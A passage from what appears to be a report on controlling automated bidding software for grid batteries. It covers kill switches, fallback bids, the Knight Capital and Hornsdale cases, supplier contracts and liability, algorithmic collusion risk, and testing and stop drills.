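The agent's reserve offers also stay in force. If the battery in the example has offered 30 MW of raise service, AEMO may keep buying that service after the battery runs out of charge at 6.12 pm. The battery's inability to deliver could go unnoticed until a disturbance, as in the $2.8 million case described earlier.

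An idle battery with 120 MWh can easily supply 30 MW, so a fallback that withdraws every reserve offer would needlessly remove a useful service. The company should keep the offers if the battery's controller works and the energy reading is reliable. It also needs to test in advance whether AEMO's calculation still accepts those offers when the energy bid is zero. The kill switch must leave the plant controller running, because it responds to changes in frequency.

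In Europe, after stopping the agent, the company may have to buy energy to meet its reserve commitment. For example, a battery might have 40 MWh stored, 15 MWh of it sold for delivery at six o'clock, and a commitment to supply 30 MW of reserve for an hour, which requires 30 MWh. After delivering the 15 MWh, it will hold 25 MWh, which is 5 MWh too little. At 85% efficiency, someone has to buy about 6 MWh to make up the shortfall.

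Energy held under a grid-security contract needs similar protection. If 20 of the 120 MWh are reserved for such a contract, the standing bid in the 72-minute example starts to use them after an hour. The plant controller should enforce the 20 MWh minimum so that it still applies when the agent stops. The grid operator's signal to release the energy must also bypass the agent.

An automatic fallback can also conflict with a direction from AEMO, because a fallback bid of zero availability would replace the bid the direction requires. The fallback program therefore needs a list of current directions, and the person on shift has to enter each one when AEMO phones.

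### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure to stop a trading program happened in the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that the broker settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that code on. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code. It no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, and lost more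 than $460 million.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but the monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

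Knight also had no procedure for halting the order router. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

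A battery company can learn from this to stop the software before diagnosing the fault, and to remember that rolling back to the previous version may also fail. But Knight's losses are a poor guide to what a NEM battery could lose, because AEMO uses only the last valid bid for each interval. A million repeated bids to sell 100 MW still sell 100 MW. On a European exchange, an agent can sell the same energy many times, which is closer to Knight's case.

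Disconnecting an automated agent is also simpler for a stockbroker than for a battery company. Once Knight stopped, it could sell its unwanted shares over time, and it had no physical power to deliver that evening. A battery company that has oversold the quarter-hour starting at seven must correct its position before trading closes. In the NEM, disconnecting the agent without submitting a fallback bid leaves the faulty bid in force.

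### Choosing how much to stop, and who decides

A company that can only stop its whole fleet will hesitate over a fault at one battery. Software for financial traders shows how narrow a stop can be. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for one such product, lets a user cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and only on the buying or selling side if desired. For batteries, the scope could follow the fault:

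| Fault | What to stop |
|---|---|
| Bad reserve offers from one part of the software | That strategy |
| Wrong stored energy reading at one battery | That unit |
| Failed data link at a site with three batteries | That site |
| Faulty software release | Every unit that uses the release |
| Stolen login or corrupted market data | The fleet, in stages where possible |

The company can stop a single strategy only if it can tell which program wrote each bid or order. In the NEM, two strategies may have contributed to the same bid, so removing one strategy's part requires a new bid for the whole battery.

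Nord Pool asks companies to decide in advance who triggers the switch and whether a second person must approve. It warns against a long confirmation process while the agent keeps trading. The trader on shift should be able to stop any unit without anyone else's approval. A confirmation screen that lists the affected batteries and the fallback for each adds a few seconds and prevents the trader from stopping the wrong site by mistake. A second person's approval is more useful at the restart, when there is time to think.

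European companies face a further difficulty when an unpublished plant fault could move prices. According to Nord Pool's 2024 newsletter, the Dutch regulator ACM advises anyone who learns such inside information not to intervene in a running algorithm. Stopping it could amount to trading on the information. Nord Pool accepts in newer guidance that a company may need to use the switch during such a period if the algorithm malfunctions. The trader should therefore record what malfunction justified the stop and when the malfunction began.

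### Automatic stops and false alarms

A program can stop an agent faster than a person can, and at any hour, but it will also stop some agents that are working correctly. If a test gives a false alarm once in 10,000 dispatch intervals, one battery will have about ten false stops a year (105,120 intervals ÷ 10,000). Ten batteries will have about 105, or two a week. On most days a false stop costs little, but one that leaves a battery idle for half an hour at the price cap costs $1.16 million in lost revenue.

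False alarms are also most likely on the worst days, when supply is short, because an agent that is working correctly then shows many rebids, large withdrawals and unusual prices, just as a faulty one does. A trading loss is also a poor trigger for an alarm, because a battery buys energy hours before selling it and so shows a loss most afternoons.

The program can stop the agent on one signal when the evidence is clear, such as when the agent offers 500 MW from a 100 MW battery or repeats a bid after the check has rejected it 20 times. For an unusual but possible bid, the program could first block price changes and alert the trader, then stop the agent only if a second source confirms the fault. Waiting one more interval can cost up to $387,000 at the price cap if the battery is running in the wrong direction, so the company has to weigh this against the cost of idle time.

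Nord Pool also suggests a "dead-man's switch". The agent regularly prompts the person monitoring it to confirm they are present, and stops trading if nobody responds. In the NEM, this would be dangerous without a fallback bid, because the standing bid would stay in force with neither a program nor a person monitoring the battery.

### When the stop command can't get through

A stop button inside the agent's interface may fail along with the agent. The button should instead act on the separate program described earlier, which holds the login for sending bids, and revoke the agent's access there. It should also run on different servers from the agent and use a different login service, so that one failed service doesn't lock traders out of both.

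Three connections can fail, with different results. If the trader loses contact with the agent, the agent keeps bidding unseen, so Nord Pool calls for remote access or a robust back-up that works without the internet. A mobile connection or a second control room could provide this. If the company loses contact with AEMO, the kill switch can stop the agent but can't replace the standing bid. The company then needs a second route to AEMO. Until that route works, the last bid stands and the battery must be able to deliver it. If the battery loses contact, a new bid may reach AEMO but the resulting target may not reach the plant, so the plant controller needs its own safe setting.

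Exchanges can provide a stop that doesn't depend on the company's software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires venues for financial instruments to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to delete them. A battery company should find out whether its power exchange offers the same service by phone, and whether it cancels open orders when a connection drops.

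### Stopping a fleet in stages

A safe fallback for one battery can disturb the grid if many batteries use it at once. Suppose a company has ten 100 MW batteries in one region, all discharging at full power. If bids of zero MW take effect for all ten at 5.05 pm, AEMO has five minutes to replace 1,000 MW. It can do so only if other units are available and can ramp up fast enough, and the price will probably jump. If the batteries were charging instead, the stop would remove 1,000 MW of demand, which could be a problem on a sunny day with little other consumption.

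Disconnecting the batteries at the plant would be worse, because AEMO would have no warning. Losing ten batteries at once could also cause a bigger disturbance than the generator failures its reserves are meant to cover.

The company can shut the fleet down gradually by blocking all ten agents at once and sending each battery a bid that falls in steps, with targets of 80, 60, 40, 20 and finally 0 MW. This puts every battery on a known bid from the start and limits the fall in the fleet's output to 200 MW per five-minute interval. Because a NEM bid covers all the remaining intervals, one file can hold the whole sequence, and it will continue even if the connection to AEMO then fails. Stopping two batteries in each interval would also limit the change to 200 MW, but it is a worse option because the last two would keep their faulty bids for another 20 minutes.

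Each battery needs about 21 MWh for this 25-minute ramp, so one with only 10 MWh left has to stop sooner. A battery that is wrongly charging during a shortage should stop at once, since ending that demand helps the grid. The control room should phone AEMO before a large stop, or immediately afterwards if there is no time to call first.

### Conditions for restarting

A restart can repeat the original fault or cause a new one, so Nord Pool advises companies to document how they will confirm that the problem is solved and who approves the agent's return. For a battery, the approver should check that:

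- someone has identified the cause and removed it, or isolated the part that failed
- the agent has fresh data and the correct stored energy
- the agent has loaded every bid, trade, override and direction from the time it was off
- the battery can deliver the first bid that the agent proposes

A European agent that does not record a manual trade may repeat it. If a trader has bought back 5 MWh but the agent still shows the battery as short, the agent will buy another 5 MWh.

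Nord Pool suggests that a new algorithm could use only 10% of its intended trading limit for the first 100 hours. That would be excessive after a brief loss of data, so the agent might instead control 25 MW for three intervals while the fallback covers the rest, then the full 100 MW if its bids and targets match. A fleet should return in stages for the same reason it stops in stages. If the company never finds the cause, it should keep the tighter limits and have a trader watch the next evening peak.

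### The kill function in European rules

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), part of the EU's rules for financial instruments, explicitly requires a kill function. A firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of its trading venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

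ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) considers whether one button has to cancel every order in every asset class. ESMA bases its answer on whether a firm can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. ESMA's draft *RTS 6* (2015) would have given compliance staff access to the kill function at all times, or direct contact with the people who have it. This would be sensible for a battery company too, since a trader may be reluctant to stop a profitable agent.

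Article 5a of REMIT requires effective arrangements for business continuity after a system failure, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. In 2024, Nord Pool only advised companies to consider one. In its April 2026 guidance, written with trading companies such as Statkraft and Vattenfall, the exchange calls a kill switch a crucial part of business continuity and says a company must be able to stop an algorithm at any time. The guidance isn't law, but a company without a kill switch would now find it harder to argue that its arrangements are effective.

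Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so a company could comply with it and still have no plan for what to do if it has sold energy the battery doesn't hold. Article 5a's wording on continuity is vaguer but suits a battery better, because it also covers what the company does after stopping the agent.

### Should Australia require the ability to suspend a model?

The AER's March proposal would require companies to be able to "suspend, limit or amend" any of their bidding models at any time. Neoen, which operates nearly 20 Australian sites with over 1.5 GW of storage, objected that it can't manage a portfolio across several regions and markets without automated bidding tools. It also opposed external certification and testing, which it said would harm its ability to respond to the market.

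Neoen is right that a large portfolio can't simply switch to manual bidding, and AFMA's comment supports this. If a rule required normal trading to continue without software, operators would need a team that sits idle nearly all year. A forced suspension during a shortage could also take useful capacity out of the market.

But the AER proposed only that companies be able to suspend their software. It didn't propose that they do so routinely or that the regulator control the switch, and its paper didn't say that the certification must be external. If Neoen can't operate without its software, a crash would have the same effect as a suspension, so it needs a fallback anyway. Its objection is therefore a better reason to require a tested fallback along with the switch than to have no switch.

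The proposal has other problems that Neoen didn't raise. The AER also wanted companies to recertify a model after any material change, which is hard to reconcile with the ability to amend it at any time. If a trader finds an error at 6 pm on an evening of extreme prices, the company would need to know whether it may correct the model first and recertify it later. Applying the duty to every model separately is also a problem, because an agent may contain one model that forecasts prices and another that plans the bids. Suspending only the forecasting model would leave the planning model without an input unless the company has a substitute, such as AEMO's own forecast.

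A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would require a participant to be able to stop any automated bidding and replace the standing bid, before the next dispatch interval where possible, with one the battery can deliver. The participant could choose its own fallback. The duty would not mention amendments, which belong with the rules on testing.

AFMA thinks it is too early for the AER to cover bidding software in its guideline, because energy ministers have asked the AEMC to lead the work on algorithmic bidding. That is a fair argument about who should write the rule and when, but the risk remains in the meantime. The AER's August bulletin asks for contingencies only in case a third-party service fails, but a company that built its own agent faces the same 72 minutes if that agent stops.

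## Overseeing bidding software supplied by another company

Many participants buy or rent their bidding software, so another company may write the code, run the servers and control the shutdown function. The participant is still responsible for every bid and therefore has to use its contract and its own technical access to secure the same control it would have over its own software.

### Who controls what

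Up to five companies can influence how one battery bids:

| Company | Usually controls | Can stop | Has no control over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Budget, contracts, appetite for risk | Trading, by instructing the participant | A bid already at AEMO |
| Market participant | Registration and standing bid | The agent, if it holds the market login | The plant's firmware |
| Trader | Daily limits and overrides | The agent, through the supplier's interface | The supplier's code |
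| Software supplier | Code, servers, price forecasts | Its own software | How the battery responds to a target |
| Battery manufacturer | Firmware, plant controller, warranty limits | The battery itself | Bids |

One company may fill several of these roles. For many Australian batteries, Fluence fills only one, because it is neither the owner nor the participant. It says its customers control the price bands, the range of prices the software may use, and how physical and risk limits enter the calculation.

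An instruction to stop can be delayed or fail as it passes between these companies. Suppose a battery's bidding agent wrongly starts selling 100 MW at 6 pm. The owner's engineer notices at 6.04 and phones the software supplier, whose help desk takes instructions only from its customer, the participant. At 6.09 the engineer reaches the participant, which has hired an outside trader for the evening. The trader presses "pause" at 6.15, but this only stops the software making new plans. The standing bid stays with AEMO, so the battery keeps selling. The trader notices at 6.25 and sends a manual bid, which takes effect at 6.30. Everyone has followed their own contract, but the battery has by then sold about 50 MWh.

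The companies could prevent this by agreeing that "stop" means the agent can no longer send bids and AEMO has accepted the fallback. They also need one person on shift who can carry out a stop, and a list of people at the other companies whose requests that person will act on immediately.

*Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a 2024 paper by staff of the Australian Energy Market Commission, cites reports that some bidding teams have only one trader on shift overnight, or none if they use an auto-bidder. It describes this as a breach of clause 4.9.2(d) of the rules, which requires people to be available at all times to respond to dispatch instructions. The evidence is anecdotal, but it conflicts with Fluence's claim that every unit has a trader on shift around the clock. Nord Pool allows a company to outsource monitoring at night, provided that somebody with access to the kill switch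 watches the algorithm whenever it trades.

### A changed setting at Hornsdale

In 2019, a supplier's update left the Hornsdale Power Reserve unable to deliver reserves it had sold, and its owner didn't notice for almost four months. *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (Besanko, 2022) sets out the agreed facts. Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd owned and operated the 100 MW battery and was its registered participant. Tesla helped operate and maintain it under contract.

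At 10.05 am on 23 July 2019, Tesla updated the battery's firmware, and the update changed a setting called droop from 1.7% to 3.7%. Droop determines how much power a battery adds or absorbs when frequency moves, and a higher percentage means a weaker response. The owner had agreed 1.7% with AEMO and registered 41 MW of response at 49.5 Hz, which is 0.5 Hz below normal. A simple formula reproduces that figure if the battery starts to respond once frequency is 0.15 Hz from normal:

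100 MW × (0.5 − 0.15) ÷ (50 × droop)

With a droop of 1.7%, the result is 41 MW. With 3.7%, it is 19 MW, or 46% of what the owner was offering.

The reduced response did not show until 9 October, 78 days after the update, when the Kogan Creek power station in Queensland tripped and frequency fell. The battery helped, but delivered less than half of the fast reserve it had sold. AEMO analysed the event and told the owner on 12 November. Tesla corrected the setting two days later.

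The owner admitted nearly 220,000 contraventions, most of them involving dispatch instructions for reserves that it could not have followed in full. The court treated them as a single course of conduct because they all came from one update and the failure to detect it. It ordered the owner to pay a $900,000 penalty and $30,000 in costs. The owner had already repaid about $3.4 million of the $6.4 million it received for these reserves during the period. The court accepted that the breaches were inadvertent and caused no actual loss.

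The case concerned the delivery of a reserve service, and the fault was in the plant's firmware, not in the bidding logic. The offers became wrong because they still described the battery as it was before the update. Even a well-designed bidding agent would make the same error if nobody told it about the change.

The owner's compliance programme reviewed the battery's performance only after major disturbances. The owner hadn't identified changes to the frequency settings as a risk, so it ran no test after the update. According to Besanko, the owner has since added checks after firmware changes, a test of the battery's frequency response at least once a week, and an automatic alarm. Tesla provides the alarm, so the weekly test is the better safeguard against another Tesla error if the owner uses its own measurements.

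### Due diligence in six steps

The AER's August bulletin and Nord Pool's April 2026 report both list checks for companies that buy bidding software. These checks form six steps when arranged in the order a company would carry them out.

The participant first has to understand the product. Nord Pool suggests asking the supplier for a plain-language description of what the algorithm is meant to do, which data it uses, and how it behaves in a stressed market or when it trades against a copy of itself. The participant needs staff who know enough to challenge the answers. It can't rely on a power exchange's technical approval, which doesn't show that the software complies with REMIT. A small owner without such staff could hire an independent engineer.

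The AER wants participants to be able to tailor the software to their own circumstances. Fluence's examples of settings include stored energy limits, warranty terms, contracts, network constraints and droop. Droop deserves particular attention after Hornsdale, because if the bidding software holds its own copy of a plant setting, the manufacturer can make that copy wrong by changing the setting on the plant. Every setting therefore needs a named source and a person who updates it. The participant should also know what happens at the ends of each permitted range. For example, if the minimum stored energy on a 200 MWh battery can be set as high as 200 MWh, a typing error could stop all sales.

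The third step is to put the duties into the contract. In an August 2026 alert on the bulletin, the law firm K&L Gates recommends checking that existing agreements allocate compliance duties, audit rights and responsibility for updates.

Nord Pool advises participants to put each substantial software update through the same approval process as a new algorithm, and to ask what changed, why, and how the supplier tested it. Suppliers and customers may disagree about which updates are substantial. For example, a supplier may see a new price forecasting model as routine maintenance, even though it can change every bid. It would be clearer to count an update as substantial if it could produce a different bid from the same inputs and settings.

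Fifth, the participant has to keep checking the supplier after signing. The AER suggests routine monitoring, checks or audits. Nord Pool asks who at the supplier can reach the trading server, whether the server logs their access and changes, and how the supplier keeps its clients' data apart. It also asks whether the supplier can provide log data within 24 hours, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to help a trader on shift.

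Finally, the participant plans for an outage. It needs to know whose servers run the algorithm, what happens if they lose their internet connection, and whom to call. The plan should also cover the supplier going out of business or leaving the country, since that outage would be permanent.

### Turning the steps into contract terms

A clause requiring the supplier to "support compliance" is too vague for a trader to use at 6 pm. The terms below are more specific. Their figures are examples for a battery in the NEM, and a buyer would have to negotiate the actual values.

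| Subject | Example term |
|---|---|
| Bids and logs | The participant receives every bid and its log entry immediately, in a format it can read without the supplier's tools |
| Override | The participant's staff can replace any bid or block the agent at any hour, without help from the supplier |
| Notice of changes | Ten working days for any change that could alter a bid; one hour for an urgent repair |
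| Refusal | The participant can delay a change for 30 days, except for repairs that the law or security requires |
| Reversal | The supplier keeps the previous version ready and can restore it within 15 minutes |
| Response times | An engineer who can change the system answers within five minutes, day and night |
| Faults at other customers | The supplier warns the participant within 15 minutes if the same fault could affect its battery |
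| Exit | Six months' notice, with all settings and logs exported |

The most important safeguard is the participant's ability to override the supplier's software. An override button on the supplier's website works without the supplier's staff, but not if the supplier's servers are down. It is safer to pass the supplier's bids through the participant's own checking program, which holds the market login. If the supplier has to send bids directly to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), the participant needs a second login and a way to revoke the supplier's access. Either arrangement would also address the Australian Energy Regulator's (AER's) concern about participants that can't verify or adjust a bid.

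A right to refuse updates is harder to obtain. A supplier that runs one version for all its customers can't easily maintain an old one for a single battery, and may charge to do it. Refusing an update that implements a new rule can also put the participant in breach. As a cheaper compromise, the supplier can release each update to a few batteries first and let the participant choose a later group. Before reversing an update, the supplier has to confirm that the old version can still read current data and settings, because restoring old software can reactivate old faults, as it did at Knight Capital.

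The supplier's response times don't replace the override. If an engineer takes five minutes to answer, a whole dispatch interval has passed before work starts. Compensation may also fall far short of the loss. If the software costs $25,000 a month and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the participant can recover at most $300,000. Running in the wrong direction for one interval at the price cap can cost $387,000.

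### Can the supplier be liable too?

Under the AER's March proposal, a supplier may be liable if it is a party to a participant's breach or "directly or indirectly concerned in" it. The AER's August bulletin repeats this, citing section 68 of the National Electricity Law and clause 40 of the law's second schedule. It adds that suppliers must ensure their services don't cause or permit non-compliance.

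AFMA called the March proposal "an extremely aggressive reading" of section 68, although it claimed no expertise in civil penalty enforcement. It said that regulators can traditionally use such provisions only after a successful action against the participant, and typically use them to prosecute "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers". It also said that penalising a company outside the market for what a participant does is wrong in principle.

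AFMA draws on the example of financial markets, where some clients send orders directly to an exchange through a broker's system. Principles from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, make the market participant responsible for these orders and require it to have adequate controls. According to AFMA, neither these principles nor Australia's market integrity rules are intended to make technology providers liable. But a provider may still be liable under a general law on involvement in a breach, even if market rules don't mention it.

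The two sides also describe section 68 differently. AFMA calls it a vicarious liability provision, which would normally make one party liable for another's conduct because of their relationship. The AER's bulletin uses the term accessorial liability, which depends on a party's own involvement. Under the AER's description, selling software to a company that later breaks the rules wouldn't by itself make the seller liable.

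Only a court can settle how far section 68 reaches, but the supplier's role and knowledge would probably both matter. A firm that runs the program on its own servers and sends a bid to AEMO every five minutes is much more closely involved in the bidding than one that licenses the program and leaves its customer to run it. If a coding error produced false rebid reasons, the case against a supplier that didn't know about the error would look weak. It would look stronger if three customers had reported the error and the supplier had left it in place for a month.

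The Hornsdale judgment didn't decide whether a supplier could be liable. Tesla performed the update that caused the breaches, but the AER brought that proceeding only against the battery's owner.

AFMA warns that the AER's approach could make suppliers less willing to offer their products in Australia, but it names no supplier that plans to leave. Fluence asked the AER to keep the statement on supplier liability out of the guideline, but it described Australia as one of its core markets and didn't threaten to withdraw. Suppliers seem more likely to raise fees and tighten liability caps than to leave. Participants would then pay for part of the added risk, while their own duties stayed the same.

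### One fault in many batteries

A fault in shared software can affect several companies in the same interval. If a supplier sends a faulty forecast to 20 batteries of 100 MW each, bids for up to 2,000 MW may change at once. Each participant sees only its own battery and may spend the first ten minutes checking its own settings. The supplier can see all 20, so the contract should require it to warn the participant about faults at other customers.

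Separate customer accounts can still fail together because they may share a forecasting model, a login service, a data feed or a template for rebid reasons. A back-up from the same supplier may use the same parts. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but an error that appears only at extreme prices could go unnoticed during a calm trial week and then reach every battery.

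A participant with several batteries could split them between two software suppliers. A fault in one supplier's software would then affect only some of the batteries, but the participant would have to vet two products and train its traders on both. The benefit is also smaller if both suppliers use the same weather forecast.

A company that needs to stop the software can shut down its own fleet in stages, but if 20 participants each stop one battery after the same warning, nobody coordinates the timing across them. Only the supplier knows how many batteries are affected, so its contracts should allow it to tell AEMO the total capacity and the regions involved without waiting for each customer's permission.

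### Could shared software raise prices?

Shared software could also push up prices even when it works as designed. The AEMC staff paper distinguishes explicit collusion, in which competitors agree on prices or quantities, from tacit collusion, in which they learn to coordinate without an agreement. Pricing algorithms can make tacit collusion easier because they react quickly and predictably to each other.

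According to the paper, several features make the NEM vulnerable. Electricity from one plant is the same as from another, demand responds little to price, and the ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the market's output in 2023. Since 2021, competitors have interacted 288 times a day instead of 48, and they have detailed data on each other's likely dispatch. In the paper's illustration, each generator withholds 10% of the capacity in its seven cheapest price bands. Each risks little if the others don't follow, and all of them earn more if the price rises.

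The paper's evidence of actual effects comes from other settings. Average margins at German petrol stations rose by 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% in postcodes with two competing stations. In a simulated market, learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The paper also describes two Amazon sellers of the same textbook. One set its price at 1.27 times its competitors' average and the other at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price, so each round raised prices by about 27%, until the book cost US$23 million. This shows that simple rules can interact badly, but it's a poor example of collusion, since hardly anyone would pay that price.

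Fluence rejects the comparison with the NEM because its software learns only to forecast prices, whereas the programs in the simulation learned how to set them. It also says that one unit's software has no information that another exists, and that no customer runs the default settings. It told the AER that coordination between customers is not technically possible.

Neoen's warning to the AER about shared software applied only to software without "appropriate ringfencing", meaning a strict separation between customers. It added that any limits on market power should take account of the power that large portfolios already hold. Neoen built its own bidding algorithm, so it has a commercial reason to prefer scrutiny of shared ones. If Fluence separates its customers as it says, it already does much of what Neoen asks for.

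Ringfencing stops a supplier from using one customer's plans to bid for another, but separate copies of a model can still make the same choice. In an example with invented prices, ten competing batteries can each sell 100 MWh over the next hour at $300/MWh, or hold half back and sell it later at $250/MWh. The next hour's price rises by $10/MWh if one battery holds back half, and by $100/MWh if all ten do.

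| Choice | Price now | Revenue now | Revenue later | Total for each battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sell everything now | $300 | $30,000 | None | $30,000 |
| One battery holds back half | $310 | $15,500 | $12,500 | $28,000 for that battery |
| All ten hold back half | $400 | $20,000 | $12,500 | $32,500 |

A battery that holds back alone loses $2,000. But suppose the supplier uses past days on which all ten batteries moved together to estimate how strongly prices react to a bid. The model may attribute the whole $100 rise to a single battery's 50 MW. Each agent then calculates that holding back is profitable, all ten do it, and the price rises by $100 as predicted. The customers might have chosen the same result in a cartel, though none of them has seen another's data.

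Nobody has shown that this happens in the NEM. Fluence lists the assumed price reaction among the settings that can differ between units, which would weaken the effect if customers choose their own values. Contracts also reduce the incentive, as the staff paper points out. A generator that has sold 80 of its 100 MW at a fixed price gains from a higher market price on only 20 MW. Eschenbaum's finding that bids from the same provider move together is consistent with the example but doesn't prove it.

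A participant's own oversight would not detect the problem, because its log would show fresh data, a true rebid reason and a plan that earned what the software predicted. The participant generally doesn't know which competitors use the same model, and asking them for their settings could raise competition concerns. It can ask the supplier whether one customer's private data trains a model that others use, and whether the supplier has simulated many copies bidding against each other.

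The AER's bulletin warns about cartels and concerted practices, but the AEMC staff paper cites legal research arguing that Australian competition law doesn't prohibit collusion that algorithms arrive at by themselves. Such collusion is also hard to detect. According to the paper, inspecting an algorithm's inputs may not show whether it can learn to collude, and making companies retrain their models as a test would be expensive.

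A regulator could at least examine bidding across companies. If the AER knew which supplier and model version each battery used, it could compare a battery's bids before and after a change of supplier, and check whether bids became more alike as more batteries used the same model. It would have to keep this information confidential. The staff paper advises against publishing information that reveals competitors' strategies or how much electricity they can store, because bidding software can use it too. The Nelson review's later recommendation to make batteries' state of charge more visible carries the same risk if the data goes to competitors as well as to AEMO and the AER.

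## Testing and auditing the controls

A company with a stop button, a written procedure and a supplier's promise of help may still be unable to stop the agent in an emergency because nobody on shift knows the password. Only trying the controls beforehand will reveal such problems. Five tests cover most of the controls, in rising order of realism: replaying past market days, running the agent alongside the live system, injecting faults, starting live operation on a limited scale, and holding unannounced drills.

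Nord Pool advises companies to test every new algorithm, and every material change to an old one, in an environment separate from live trading. It distinguishes an algorithm's compatibility with the exchange's systems from its behaviour. An agent can submit a bid file that the market accepts and still sell a battery's energy at the wrong time, so passing a compatibility test is weak evidence that the agent works as intended. Nord Pool also recommends documenting any departure from the usual test procedure and the reason for it.

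### Replaying past market days

In a replay, the agent receives saved data from a past day, one dispatch interval at a time, and produces the bids it would have sent. The evening of 21 June 2026 in South Australia is a good test case because batteries ran low while prices were extreme. The tester checks whether the battery could have delivered each bid and whether each stated reason matches the data.

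A replay can also show what an update changes. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same year of data and lists every interval in which their bids differ. If each interval takes two seconds to calculate, the 105,120 intervals in a year take about 58 hours on one computer, or about three hours on 20.

A test on past days must give the agent only the information available at the time. At 5 pm, it should receive the forecast of the 7 pm price that AEMO had published by then, not a later correction. A learning agent must also be tested on days that were not used in its training, or it may do well only because it was trained on the outcomes.

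A replay shows that the agent stays within its limits on the days tested. It is much weaker evidence of profit, because the saved prices don't react to the agent's bids. At one point on 21 June, AEMO needed so little high-priced capacity that another 100 MW battery selling at a low price would probably have lowered the market price, but the replay would still value the battery's sales at the saved price.

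Days like that are also rare. A tester can invent harder days by removing more wind or raising prices to the new cap, but those days include only the problems the tester thought of.

### Running beside the live system

For the next test, the company connects the new agent to live data but blocks its bids, while the existing agent or a trader runs the battery. This can expose faults that don't show up with clean historical data, such as late data, a wrong clock or a program that crashes after nine days. It also shows how often the checks raise false alarms, before those checks can block a real bid.

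The battery follows the existing agent's bids, which complicates the comparison with the new agent. If the new agent would have sold 50 MWh at 5 pm but the existing one held it, the real battery still has that energy at 6 pm. The tester can reset the new agent to the real state of charge in every interval, but this tests each bid and not the whole plan. A simulated battery would test the plan, but its charge would drift from the real battery's. Running a second copy of the new agent costs little, so the tester can use both methods.

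A trial during a quiet month provides little evidence of how the agent would perform under extreme conditions. If a region has five extreme days a year, spread randomly, a 30-day trial has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. In practice, extreme days tend to cluster, so a trial in June may be more informative than a longer one in spring. Even a perfect trial doesn't test the route to the market, because the agent never sends a bid.

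### Injecting faults

The tester deliberately introduces faults into a test copy of the system, such as freezing the price forecast, reversing the sign for charging, or cutting the connection to AEMO just after a bid is sent. Before each test, they write down which check should trigger, how quickly, and who should see the alarm. The test should continue until a person responds to the alarm, because staff may ignore an automatic message, as they did at Knight Capital.

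A check that catches a 20 MWh error in the stored energy may miss a 3 MWh error, which is worth up to $70,000 at the price cap. Repeating the test with errors of 20, 10, 5 and 2 MWh shows how small an error the check can detect. The tester should also send bids that are unusual but correct, such as an offer at $15,000 during a forecast shortage, because a check that blocks them has also failed.

Nord Pool suggests several test scenarios in which all systems work but the market behaves unusually. The algorithm might interact with another that has a similar or opposite strategy, or trading might pause for maintenance. Another participant might also trick it into causing a drastic price movement. In the NEM, for example, a competitor could withdraw capacity at noon to raise AEMO's evening price forecast, then return it just before dispatch. An agent that relies on the forecast would hold its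 energy for a high evening price that does not occur.

Testing the controls against a list of faults shows only whether they catch those faults. Someone who didn't design the controls should therefore choose some of the faults, and the company should add every real incident to the list.

### A limited live start

In a limited start, the agent sends real bids but controls only part of the battery. In Nord Pool's example of 10% for 100 hours, the agent would control 10 MW of a 100 MW battery, and a fixed schedule would cover the rest. This is the first test of the whole chain, from the market login to the battery's response. Nord Pool adds that a limited start doesn't replace testing before deployment.

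A hundred hours contain 1,200 dispatch intervals but only about four evening peaks, so a fault that occurs once a day at sunset would appear only about four times. A 10 MW limit also means the battery's bids hardly affect the price, and the battery may never come near the point where energy sales make its reserves unavailable. The company can raise the limit to 25, 50 and then 100 MW, waiting for at least one evening peak at each step. Nord Pool suggests approving limits as a range, which would let the trading desk raise them without a new approval each time.

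### A stop drill for the example battery

The earlier tests mostly check the software, whereas a drill also tests the people who have to use it. Before the drill, a manager makes sure that AEMO has issued no direction to the battery, that no shortage is likely, and that another person can cancel the drill. The manager then triggers a simulated alarm without telling the trader when it will happen.

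The fallback bid in a live drill is a real rebid, so the battery must be able to deliver it and the stated reason must be true, such as "Planned test of automated bidding stop". The AER encourages participants to contact it about their obligations, so a company can discuss the wording before its first drill. Most drills can reduce the battery's offer from 100 to 90 MW rather than to zero, which tests every step with little effect on the market.

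The limits for passing a test should be based on the loss the owner can bear. For example, a faulty agent might sell a battery's full output of 100 MW at $200 per MWh shortly before the price rises to the cap of $23,200. Each minute uses 1.67 MWh that could have earned $23,000 more per MWh later, a loss of about $38,300. If the owner can bear a loss of $500,000, they can tolerate about 13 minutes of this output.

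AEMO's timetable can use up 7.5 of those minutes. A fallback bid that just misses one dispatch interval has to wait five minutes for the next, and the five-minute ramp down to zero then uses as much energy as 2.5 minutes at full power. The time left from the start of the fault to AEMO's acceptance of the fallback is therefore

500,000 ÷ 38,300 − 7.5 = about 5.5 minutes

The company could allow 2.5 minutes from fault to alarm, which it measures in the injected-fault tests, and 2.5 minutes from alarm to acceptance. That leaves half a minute spare and gives these limits for the drill:

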